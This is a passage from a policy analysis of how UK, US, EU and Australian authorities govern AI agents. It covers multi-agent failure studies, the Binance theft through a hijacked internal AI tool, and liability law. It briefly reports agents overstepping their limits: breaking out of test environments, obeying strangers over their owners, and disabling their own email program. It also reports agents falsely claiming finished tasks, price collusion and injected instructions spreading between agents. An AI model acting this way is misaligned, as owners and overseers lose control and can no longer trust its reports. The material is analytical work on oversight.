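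The DRCF had examined the problem in March in *The Future of Agentic AI*. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how agentic systems can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, and expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not designed to address. According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF distinguishes five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The last two are still largely theoretical.

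Firms want regulators to coordinate and to set outcome-based rules that vary with the level of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Under such rules, a simple assistant would not need the same precautions as a more autonomous agent. But users can often change an agent's level of autonomy, for example by switching off the screen that asks for their approval. A provider would therefore have to prepare for the most autonomous setting it offers, even if few customers choose it.

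### What the regulators ask of firms

On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together. The relevant law includes rules on payments and cyber security as well as the subjects in the table. The regulators say that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to a press report of the statement cited in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* reports that Karen Croxson of the CMA likewise said at an event in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

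The regulators followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November. The DRCF (2026) addressed it to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI, and used it to set out what the regulators expect of firms. KBY Technologies lists the main expectations, drawing on two published accounts:

- Before launch, a firm must meet its legal obligations and check whether its service needs authorisation or registration.
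- It must assess the risks and guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations.
- Users must stay in control and understand the risks specific to agents.
- The agent must not undermine the resilience of the systems it connects to.
- The firm must assess later changes to the product in the same way and keep talking to the regulators after launch.

The point about resilience is easy to overlook because agents can strain a firm's systems without making any mistakes. If a million of a bank's customers each check their balance once a day, the bank receives a million requests, but it receives 144 million if their agents check every ten minutes. The bank has to keep its systems running even though the agents' provider controls how often they check.

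The regulators also remind banks, telecoms companies and other businesses that they keep their own duties to customers when they make deals with agent providers. A bank would still have to handle a disputed payment properly if the customer's agent had made it. The agent's provider might be responsible too, so the two companies should agree in advance who investigates and who keeps which records.

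The letter's most critical passage concerns firms' contact with the regulators before launch. The regulators wrote that some firms had engaged early and constructively, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open ..." (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

The words "across the relevant regulators" suggest that some firms had spoken to one regulator but not another. A provider that consulted only the CMA about the washing machine could launch with fair terms and conditions and still offer credit without authorisation. The forum helps its members share what they know, but this does not help if a firm has told none of them about a feature. The UK could require providers to send one notice to all four regulators before launch, describing what the agent can access, buy and pay for. The regulators would not have to approve the product, so the duty need not cause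 much delay.

### The launch of Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. Meta had told the CMA about its plans beforehand, and the two had talked for several weeks. The CMA (2026) reports that Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The statement does not specify the changes, so other providers cannot use them as a model.

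The CMA expects a supplier's marketing, its terms and the agent's behaviour to be consistent. Lawyers can read the terms before launch, but only real use shows whether an agent behaves as its supplier says. The CMA said it would closely review how Muse works in practice. Companies have some reason to follow its informal advice because, since April 2025, it has been able to fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

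The ICO and the FCA also issued statements on launch day. According to Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026), the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said his office had told Meta before the launch that users must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The FCA warned technology firms to check whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice or payments. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that a firm cannot avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

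The CMA also encouraged consumers to check an agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggested that some might prefer to start slowly. This resembles the responsibility Singapore gives end users, but the CMA is clearer that the main responsibility lies with suppliers. Suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limits, so it is up to them to understand the risks and act on them. Consumers must also be able to easily change what the agent can access and how independently it works.

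The four regulators have set up a form where people can describe their experience with Muse or other agents. The woman in Leeds can use it without working out whether her complaint concerns credit, privacy or misleading advice, and the reports together could reveal a pattern that no single customer would notice. But people can report only the problems they see. If the agent overlooked an identical machine that cost £30 less, she would probably never know. A regulator would have to have the agent make test purchases and compare its choices with the best offers available to detect that kind of fault.

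### How far existing law goes

On 8 October the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Existing data protection law already gives the ICO a way to make such enquiries. That law covers only personal data but, unlike California's reporting law, it can apply even when nobody has been physically hurt. The ICO has not found anyone in breach.

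Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that organisations could not use an agent's autonomy as "an excuse for poor compliance". Ten major developers have changed how they protect personal data or promised to do so, and the ICO is checking whether they keep their promises. But the ICO acknowledged that current ways of training models make it technically difficult to comply with British data protection law, and it is discussing the limits of the law with the government. It opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to inform new guidance and a statutory code. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts have to take it into account where it is relevant.

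According to MLex, the four regulators said in April that the challenges posed by agents were outpacing existing oversight, and that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control. This is compatible with their insistence that existing law applies, because the law can make a provider responsible for a misleading recommendation without specifying how to test for one. It can also require that consumers stay in control without specifying whether an agent should ask before it spends £20. If the agent asks every time, its user may soon approve purchases as automatically as the employee at the Singapore shop.

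Here the British regulators could borrow from Singapore's approach by publishing a common list of the records they would expect to see after something went wrong, such as the permissions, approvals, test results and notices in the refund example. Firms would know what to prepare, and could prepare it once for all four regulators. The risk is that some firms would produce the documents and stop thinking about the agent. That would be harder if the regulators asked for results, such as the share of invented claims that an employee approved.

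The regulators' guidance also leaves out much of the public sector. Tom Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, complains that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. If an agent makes a mistake in a benefit application, its user may lose money they need for rent. Loosemore argues that rules for such cases should not simply follow the rules for online shopping. The department that pays the benefit is both a public authority and a party to the transaction, so it could set conditions for agents without waiting for new legislation.

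### What companies report about their agents

Reports to the Hiroshima AI Process give some idea of how organisations manage agents in practice. The process grew out of Japan's G7 presidency, and organisations voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they handle AI risks. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) analysed the latest reports for the OECD's AI policy website. Of the 31 organisations covered, 26 build or deploy agents for purposes such as customer service, legal research and healthcare.

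Twenty of those 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 (62%) explain how they include agents in risk management over a system's lifetime. Only eight (31%) describe assessments of the whole system, which cover the agent's tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings as well as its model. One of the eight is a tiny company that examines what each AI tool "could do without human action", so size does not seem to be the obstacle.

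The refund agent shows what the narrower assessments can miss. Suppose the shop later lets the agent send gift vouchers to unhappy customers through a separate tool with no spending limit. A test of the model might confirm that its answers are accurate and polite, and an engineer who checked the payment service would find both refund caps in place. Only someone who looked at the two tools together would notice that a customer could persuade the agent to send a $500 voucher instead of a refund.

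Written reports are less informative about autonomy and human oversight, because the same sentence can describe very different arrangements. "An employee approves large refunds" could describe someone who catches nearly every bad claim or someone who catches fewer than half. The OECD has also published *Agentic AI in Organisations*, a study based on interviews with practitioners. According to Russo and Choi, it explores the challenges of autonomy and human oversight, how agents fit into an organisation's work, and how agents interact with one another. Interviewers can ask how often the employee rejects a refund and what happens when she does, but they depend on people agreeing to talk and remembering accurately.

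### The bias of voluntary reports

An organisation with good practices has more reason to volunteer a report than one with something to hide, so voluntary reports can overstate how common good practices are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 companies use agents and 200 of them (20%) assess the whole system. If one in ten of these careful companies sends in a report, but only one in fifty of the others does, the analysts receive 20 reports from careful companies and 16 from the rest. In that sample, 56% of companies assess the whole system, nearly three times the true share.

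If the same difference in willingness to report applied to the OECD data, the 31% who described such assessments would correspond to only about 8% of all companies with agents. The real difference is unknown, so the 8% illustrates the bias and is not an estimate. It does suggest that low figures in voluntary reports are more informative than high ones. Even among the companies that reported, which probably take more care than average, fewer than a third described an assessment of the whole system.

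On the other hand, eight may be too low a count even for the 26, because some organisations may assess the whole system without saying so. The figures also give every organisation equal weight, although one may have a handful of research agents and another may have built agents into thousands of product releases. The share of organisations with good practices can therefore differ greatly from the share of agents that benefit from them.

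The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. The researchers selected 30 prominent agents themselves and documented them from public information and correspondence with the developers, so a company could not stay out of the index by declining to report. Most developers shared little about safety and evaluations. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. However, a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks the same in the index as one that does no tests.

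The OECD figures look better than the index partly because the two measure different things. A company can truthfully report that it tests its refund agent before every update without publishing that the agent refused 24 of 400 valid claims. An authority with the power to demand documents could learn more by choosing 30 deployers at random and asking each for its permissions, approvals, test results and complaints. Careful companies would be no more likely than others to appear in the sample, and the authority could read the test results instead of a description of the tests.

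## Failures between agents of different organisations

A company can test its own agent with every tool the agent uses, but those tests don't cover the agents of its suppliers and customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong when such agents interact. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government, which has not adopted it as policy. The report's central claim is that some failures arise between agents in ways "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

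### What each party can control

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can stop any of them, as OpenAI could in July when its own agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. In the second, agents from several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, with no common authority. The table shows some of the main failures in the second setting and who can act against them.

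| Failure | What each company can do | What a shared agreement can add | What the shared platform can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents interpret the same message differently | Use structured forms instead of free text | Define the terms; test the agents together | Enforce one message format |
| Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | Filter incoming text; limit permissions | Require joint security tests | Monitor channels; tag data with its origin |
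| Agents use up a shared resource | Little, if competitors don't hold back too | Set usage limits | Enforce quotas; slow or pause heavy use |
| Pricing agents settle on high prices | Monitor the agents' reasoning | Make that monitoring compulsory | Look for matching price moves; suspend agents |
| An agent makes a deal that its owner did not authorise | Require approval for large purchases | Define what counts as a commitment | Confirm the terms; allow time to cancel |

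Of these failures, internal governance is least likely to catch collusion on prices, because the companies involved profit from it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit means of communicating. They were much simpler than today's agents, and most of the evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulations.

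### Eighteen bags or eighteen crates

In one of the report's examples, an order form lists coffee, a quantity of 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The form is complete, so neither agent has an obvious reason to ask for clarification.

The mistake becomes expensive if the buyer's agent keeps trying. Suppose the buyer is a café, the supplier is a roaster, and a crate holds 24 bags. A standing contract sets the price, so the form doesn't show it. The café lets its agent order up to 25 bags at a time. The roaster lets its agent accept orders of up to 20 crates and immediately buy the raw coffee for them, at $5 a bag.

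When nothing arrives on 7 March, the café's agent orders another 18 bags for the next day, 03-08-2026. The roaster's agent books 18 more crates for 3 August. This continues daily until the order for 12 March, which the roaster's agent books for 3 December. The order for 13 March finally fails, because there is no thirteenth month, and the error message reaches a person. By then the roaster's agent has accepted six orders:

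6 orders × 18 crates × 24 bags = 2,592 bags

The roaster has spent $12,960 on raw coffee for a café that wanted 18 bags and has still received none. Neither agent exceeded its limits. The café's log shows confirmed orders that never arrived, so the roaster looks unreliable, while in the roaster's log the café looks like a customer planning well ahead.

| What the companies need | What it would show | How it would help |
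|---|---|---|
| A log of how each agent interpreted the order | Bags in March on one side, crates from July on the other | Reveals the cause |
| The same order number in both logs | Which entries belong together | Lets someone compare them quickly |
| A verified identity for the agent and its owner | All six orders came from one small café | Gives the roaster a reason to question the second order |
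| A confirmation that spells out the terms | "432 bags on 3 July 2026" | Lets the café's agent reject the first order |
| A named contact at each company who can freeze orders | Whom to call on the evening of 7 March | Stops the repeat orders |
| A waiting period before the roaster buys | Which orders are not yet final | Lets either side cancel without a loss |

Either company could have limited the damage alone. For example, a weekly cap of 40 bags would have stopped the café's agent after two orders. The claim that a single organisation's controls cannot address such failures is therefore too strong for this case. It does hold for diagnosing the failure, which requires both companies' logs.

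Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its part of a shared log with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce. The signature commits the company to what it recorded, though it doesn't prove that an entry is true. The companies would need to share only the entries about their joint orders, which would protect most of their commercial secrets.

If the café shut down its agent on 9 March, the roaster would still have the orders it had already accepted. The café therefore also has to tell the roaster which orders are in doubt.

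Knowing an agent's identity is also of limited use without up-to-date information about its authority. In another of the report's examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. Without that check, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, and who pays depends on the contract and the law.

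### Whose agent is it?

The café and the roaster know whom their agents work for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when many people can talk to the same agent. They gave six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, email, a chat service, file storage and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

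Each agent had an owner, but some followed instructions from other people, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

If an agent deletes files at a stranger's request, responsibility is hard to assign, because the stranger asked for the deletion, the owner gave the agent access to the files, and the model's provider influenced how readily it complies. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the harm. They also found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when it had not. Because an agent's own account may be wrong, a shared log should record what happened in the systems the agent used.

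The study describes eleven cases and doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the agents resisted some of the attempts. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software was unreliable.

### When everyone does only their own part

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on the same work. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500:

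(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

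The transcripts suggest diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

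The researchers then tried several remedies on the sepsis task. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only with some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, improved the teams' results by 26 points on average. A safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared with everyone, improved them by 15 points. Combining the two improved them by 32 points, and was also the most reliable remedy on the news task.

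All these agents ran on Claude models, shared a goal and had a common manager. The café and the roaster have no common manager to appoint a safety lead. Their contract could make the roaster responsible for checking unusual orders, but the roaster could not change the café's agent, so the remedy would probably work less well between companies.

### When every user has a separate agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came closer to the situation between companies by giving each agent a different user. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs each. The users competed for a computing budget, a place in a queue for software changes, appointments at a clinic, or a say in a group order or booking. In each case the researchers compared separate agents with a single agent that served everyone.

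The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four environments, even when they could send each other messages. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, as shares of the best possible result:

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
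| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | About 70% | Stricter booking instructions for every agent |

In the fourth environment, the single agent fulfilled a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5 and changed nothing else, 46% succeeded. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped (47%), but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

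Larger groups also had more agents that did nothing. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

For four of the five models, agents at the clinic did at least as well when they could not message each other as when they could. All the agents could read the same patient notes and calendar. This suggests that a shared record of orders could be more useful to the café and the roaster than a chat channel between their agents.

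The study is a limited guide to business because the researchers designed the scenarios so that users' requests would conflict, and the single agent could see every request. Competing companies would rarely let one agent see all their plans. But a marketplace could add a check like the one on unread messages without learning either side's bargaining position.

### Who could set shared rules

Contracts are the quickest way to set rules for identity, logging and shutdown. The café and the roaster could agree this week on units, a date format, a contact person and a waiting period. But a café with forty suppliers would need forty such agreements, and its agent would have to follow all of them.

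A platform can set one rule for everyone who uses it. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. A marketplace could also verify who owns each agent, keep the shared log and suspend both agents when their records disagree. But it can enforce its rules only on its own platform, and it may hesitate to suspend a customer who brings in a lot of business.

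Standards bodies can make identities and logs work across platforms. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists at least eight organisations working on AI standards. She finds less direct duplication than one might expect between W3C, which sets standards for the web, and the IETF, which sets them for the internet. Reid and colleagues worry that software vendors will adopt incompatible standards, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems. Both may be right, since standards that cover different subjects can still fail to work together.

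Only regulators can bind unwilling companies. They are needed most where the participants profit from the failure, as they do from high prices, and on the open internet, where no one else can require an agent to identify its owner. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an average of 88 agents per person.

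No authority can enforce a shutdown across the open internet, but a regulator could make each company responsible for stopping its own agents. It could require every company whose agents act outside its own systems to publish an emergency contact who is always available and can stop those agents. The contact would help only if the victim could tell which company's agent it was dealing with, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

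### What NIST has produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. NIST wants to support industry-led standards, help develop open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on agents' identity and security. Any resulting guidelines will be voluntary.

NIST first asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. It also planned listening sessions with the financial, healthcare and education sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two posts on agent identity followed. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared in October. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies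 themselves had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December. Common terms would help two companies describe the same attack, but nobody attacked the café or the roaster, whose agents need common terms for ordinary business, such as quantities and delivery dates. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

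### The case against fixing standards early

Companies still have little experience to base standards on. In consultations for the Australian report, Reid and colleagues found that businesses rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. A detailed standard written now would rest largely on simulations and guesses about how companies will use agents.

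The experiments give another reason to wait. A lead agent greatly improved the use of the computing budget but barely improved group orders, so requiring every group of agents to have one would impose a burden without a reliable benefit. A standard could also entrench the products of the companies that helped write it, and an identity system that every agent must use would be an attractive target for attackers.

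These objections are weaker against basic record-keeping than against rules on how agents should be organised or negotiate. However their agents develop, companies will need to know who placed an order, what it meant and whom to call. Some of the necessary standards already exist. ISO 8601, an international standard from 1988, puts the year first and the day last, so the café's date would be 2026-03-07. Marketplaces could require that format now, along with a unit for every quantity, and leave the rules on leads and negotiation until companies have tried them with real customers and suppliers.

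## The Binance theft and liability for harm done through AI tools

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They reached its wallets, the systems that store and send cryptocurrency, by hijacking one of the company's AI tools. Unlike the failures that arise between different organisations' agents, this one has culprits, but nobody can expect to collect damages from them. The loss therefore falls on the companies that might have prevented the theft, or on their customers. The rules for dividing such losses affect how careful each company is beforehand.

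### From a tampered download to the wallets

Binance published its first report on 3 November. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when a member of the wallet team downloaded software that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had already learned what this engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

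In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Nine days later they launched the theft from one of those computers, using credentials stolen from the other.

The first withdrawals took four minutes, but the last came nearly four hours after the attack began. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every kind of transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures during the theft to revoke the attackers' authorisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, which left about $3.45 billion missing.

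On 31 October, the FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). The US Secret Service agreed, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea rejects the accusation.

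### What is known about the AI tool

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element. He says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the stolen credentials were all familiar, and that none of those steps needed an AI model.

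Neither Muncaster nor The Straits Times says who supplied the tool's model or what the tool could do, so it may not have been an agent. Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* that Binance is keeping some technical details secret so that other attackers cannot use them, and that it has promised an independent review.

At least two explanations fit what Binance has disclosed. The attackers may have given the tool instructions that a better model would have refused. Or the tool may have done only what any engineer at that computer could ask of it, in which case the fault lay in its permissions. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits the second explanation slightly better, though a careful company would have done this in either case.

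Some commentary gives AI a larger role in the theft than the evidence supports. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June. But the tampered download was an ordinary program for installing software, and anyone who needed it for another reason could have made the same mistake. Landymore also wonders whether the fake recruiter's photos and videos were made with AI, but says this is speculation.

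### Who should have done what

An AI tool's supplier should make it hard to hijack, tell customers how it can fail and repair flaws quickly. In September, security researchers disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four leading AI coding agents, according to the AI Governance Institute's *AI Governance Weekly* (2026). It let attackers take over a developer's computer even if the developer's employer allowed only approved plug-ins. The flaw has no known connection with Binance, but it shows why a customer's precautions may depend on the supplier's. If Binance built its tool on another company's model, it had some of the supplier's duties.

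Binance's security staff had to limit what the tool could reach, and they had a warning in June. Replacing a computer removes malicious software, but the attackers keep what they have learned, so the staff had reason to expect another attempt on the wallet team. OpenAI's repair of its software store in July was similarly incomplete. But the June warning may not have stood out, because Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, more than one a week.

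Officials and security experts had warned about fake job interviews for years, so the danger was foreseeable. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers need controls on what staff can download and run on work laptops, but conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, which would confine the malicious software even if the engineer suspected nothing.

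Management decides how much money to keep in wallets connected to the internet and whether to pay for separate machines. It should also have made sure staff had practised revoking a stolen authorisation. Segal adds a cheaper measure, which is for the company to promise in advance not to punish engineers who report a suspected fake interview, since reporting one means admitting to job hunting. He has no evidence that fear of punishment delayed a report at Binance.

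Financial regulators cannot supervise individual laptops, but they can require an exchange to test its emergency procedures and limit the amount at risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms, including licensed crypto companies, to test their systems, manage the risks from technology suppliers and report major incidents. An inspector who asked Binance to demonstrate a revocation might have discovered that it had no adequate procedure. But Binance operates in many countries, and each regulator can easily assume that another has asked.

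### Treating a model as an insider

In October, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

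Banks have long worked on this principle. An employee who prepares a large payment cannot also approve it, however trustworthy they are. Binance could have given the AI tool its own account with narrow permissions and required a second person to approve any attempt to reach a wallet engineer's computer. Being able to stop the tool would not have been enough, because Binance began investigating only after an alert about large transfers on 29 October, nine days after the attackers used the tool.

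Comparing the model to an insider is less helpful for deciding who pays. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work, so the comparison makes the deployer responsible and leaves out the developer. That would suit Microsoft, which sells AI tools to other companies. A bank can't make a cashier's old school pay for what the cashier steals, but a model's developer, unlike a school, often controls the model after the sale and can fix every customer's copy.

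### Developer, deployer or both

Binance has accepted the loss for now, promising in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October to cover all of it from an emergency fund and the company's own money. EU law would similarly require a licensed exchange that holds customers' crypto to compensate them for assets lost through an incident attributable to it, up to their market value at the time. According to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Kathryn Westmore of the trade body UK Finance suggested the day after the theft that users' own security had played a part. But Binance's later report traces the theft to its engineers' computers and its own wallets, so there is little reason to make customers pay.

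It is harder to say whether Binance could recover some of the money from the tool's supplier. The law can require proof of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which makes even a careful company pay. Either standard can apply to the developer, the deployer or both.

| | Applied to Binance | Conduct it rewards | Conduct it may encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
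| Developer liability | The model's developer pays if a fault in the model helped the attackers | Testing against hijacking, and repairs that protect every customer | Customers give the tool more access than it needs |
| Deployer liability | Binance bears the whole loss | Narrow permissions, separate machines, quick detection | Developers neglect flaws that customers cannot find |
| Shared liability | A court divides the loss according to each company's contribution | Precautions by both, and records that prove them | Long disputes in which each company blames the other |

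If only deployers are liable, a developer may leave a flaw in place even when repairing it would save far more than it costs. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 200 customers an average of $1 million a year, and repairing it would cost the developer $50 million. The repair would save customers $200 million a year in total, but no single customer would pay $50 million to save $1 million a year. Customers could threaten to change suppliers, but only if they knew about the flaw. A developer that had to pay their losses would have its own reason to repair the flaw.

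Developer liability has the opposite weakness. Suppose Binance could keep the tool away from the wallet engineers' computers for $100,000. The developer does not know which computers those are, and Binance would have less reason to spend the money if the developer had to pay for any theft. Shared liability gives both companies a reason to act, so it suits this case best, provided a court can establish how much each contributed to the theft. If the model worked as intended and only the permissions were wrong, Binance's share should be 100%.

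Existing law may not produce that result. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argued in December that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. Such gaps can arise from ordinary contract and negligence law. A developer's contract often caps what a business customer can claim, sometimes at the fees the customer has paid. People outside the contract can sue for negligence, but American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. A developer could therefore pay very little even if a fault in its model contributed to a theft of billions.

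### Criminal liability for executives

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed criminal liability in September, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken out of test environments. According to the AI Governance Institute, he said that executives, not their AI systems, are personally criminally liable for agents' misconduct. The institute calls this a "named enforcement posture", which seems premature because the Treasury does not prosecute crimes. The Justice Department does, but its statement on AI-linked crimes named no specific conduct or company.

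Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer, as they can with damages, so they should take the threat seriously. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the defendant knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. An executive who learned that attackers controlled an AI tool and left it running might be guilty. Neither Binance's account nor the FBI's statement suggests that anyone at Binance did this.

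The need to prove knowledge also gives executives a reason not to ask questions. American food and drug law avoids this problem. Under *United States v. Park*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if the manager did not know about it. However, this approach works only where there is a rule to violate, and few such rules exist for a company's internal AI tools.

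### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes a broader form of strict liability. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even without proof of negligence, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so they could not apply to a tool Binance was already using in October.

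Several provisions would help the victims of a hijacked agent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The fact that a hacker exploited the defect does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply a security update. If the defect is in a component, such as the underlying model, the component's maker can be liable too.

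Even so, Binance could not claim against its supplier under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for business, data used for professional purposes or purely financial loss. A patient could claim if a hijacked agent changed the dose of a medicine. An exchange's customer would have more difficulty, since the thieves moved the cryptocurrency without damaging it. The job applicant in Lyon whom an agent unfairly rejected could not claim, because the directive does not cover discrimination alone.

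Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but EU member states may restrict this defence. This matters for AI models because even their developers cannot fully predict what the models will do. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

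### Can liability replace rules made in advance?

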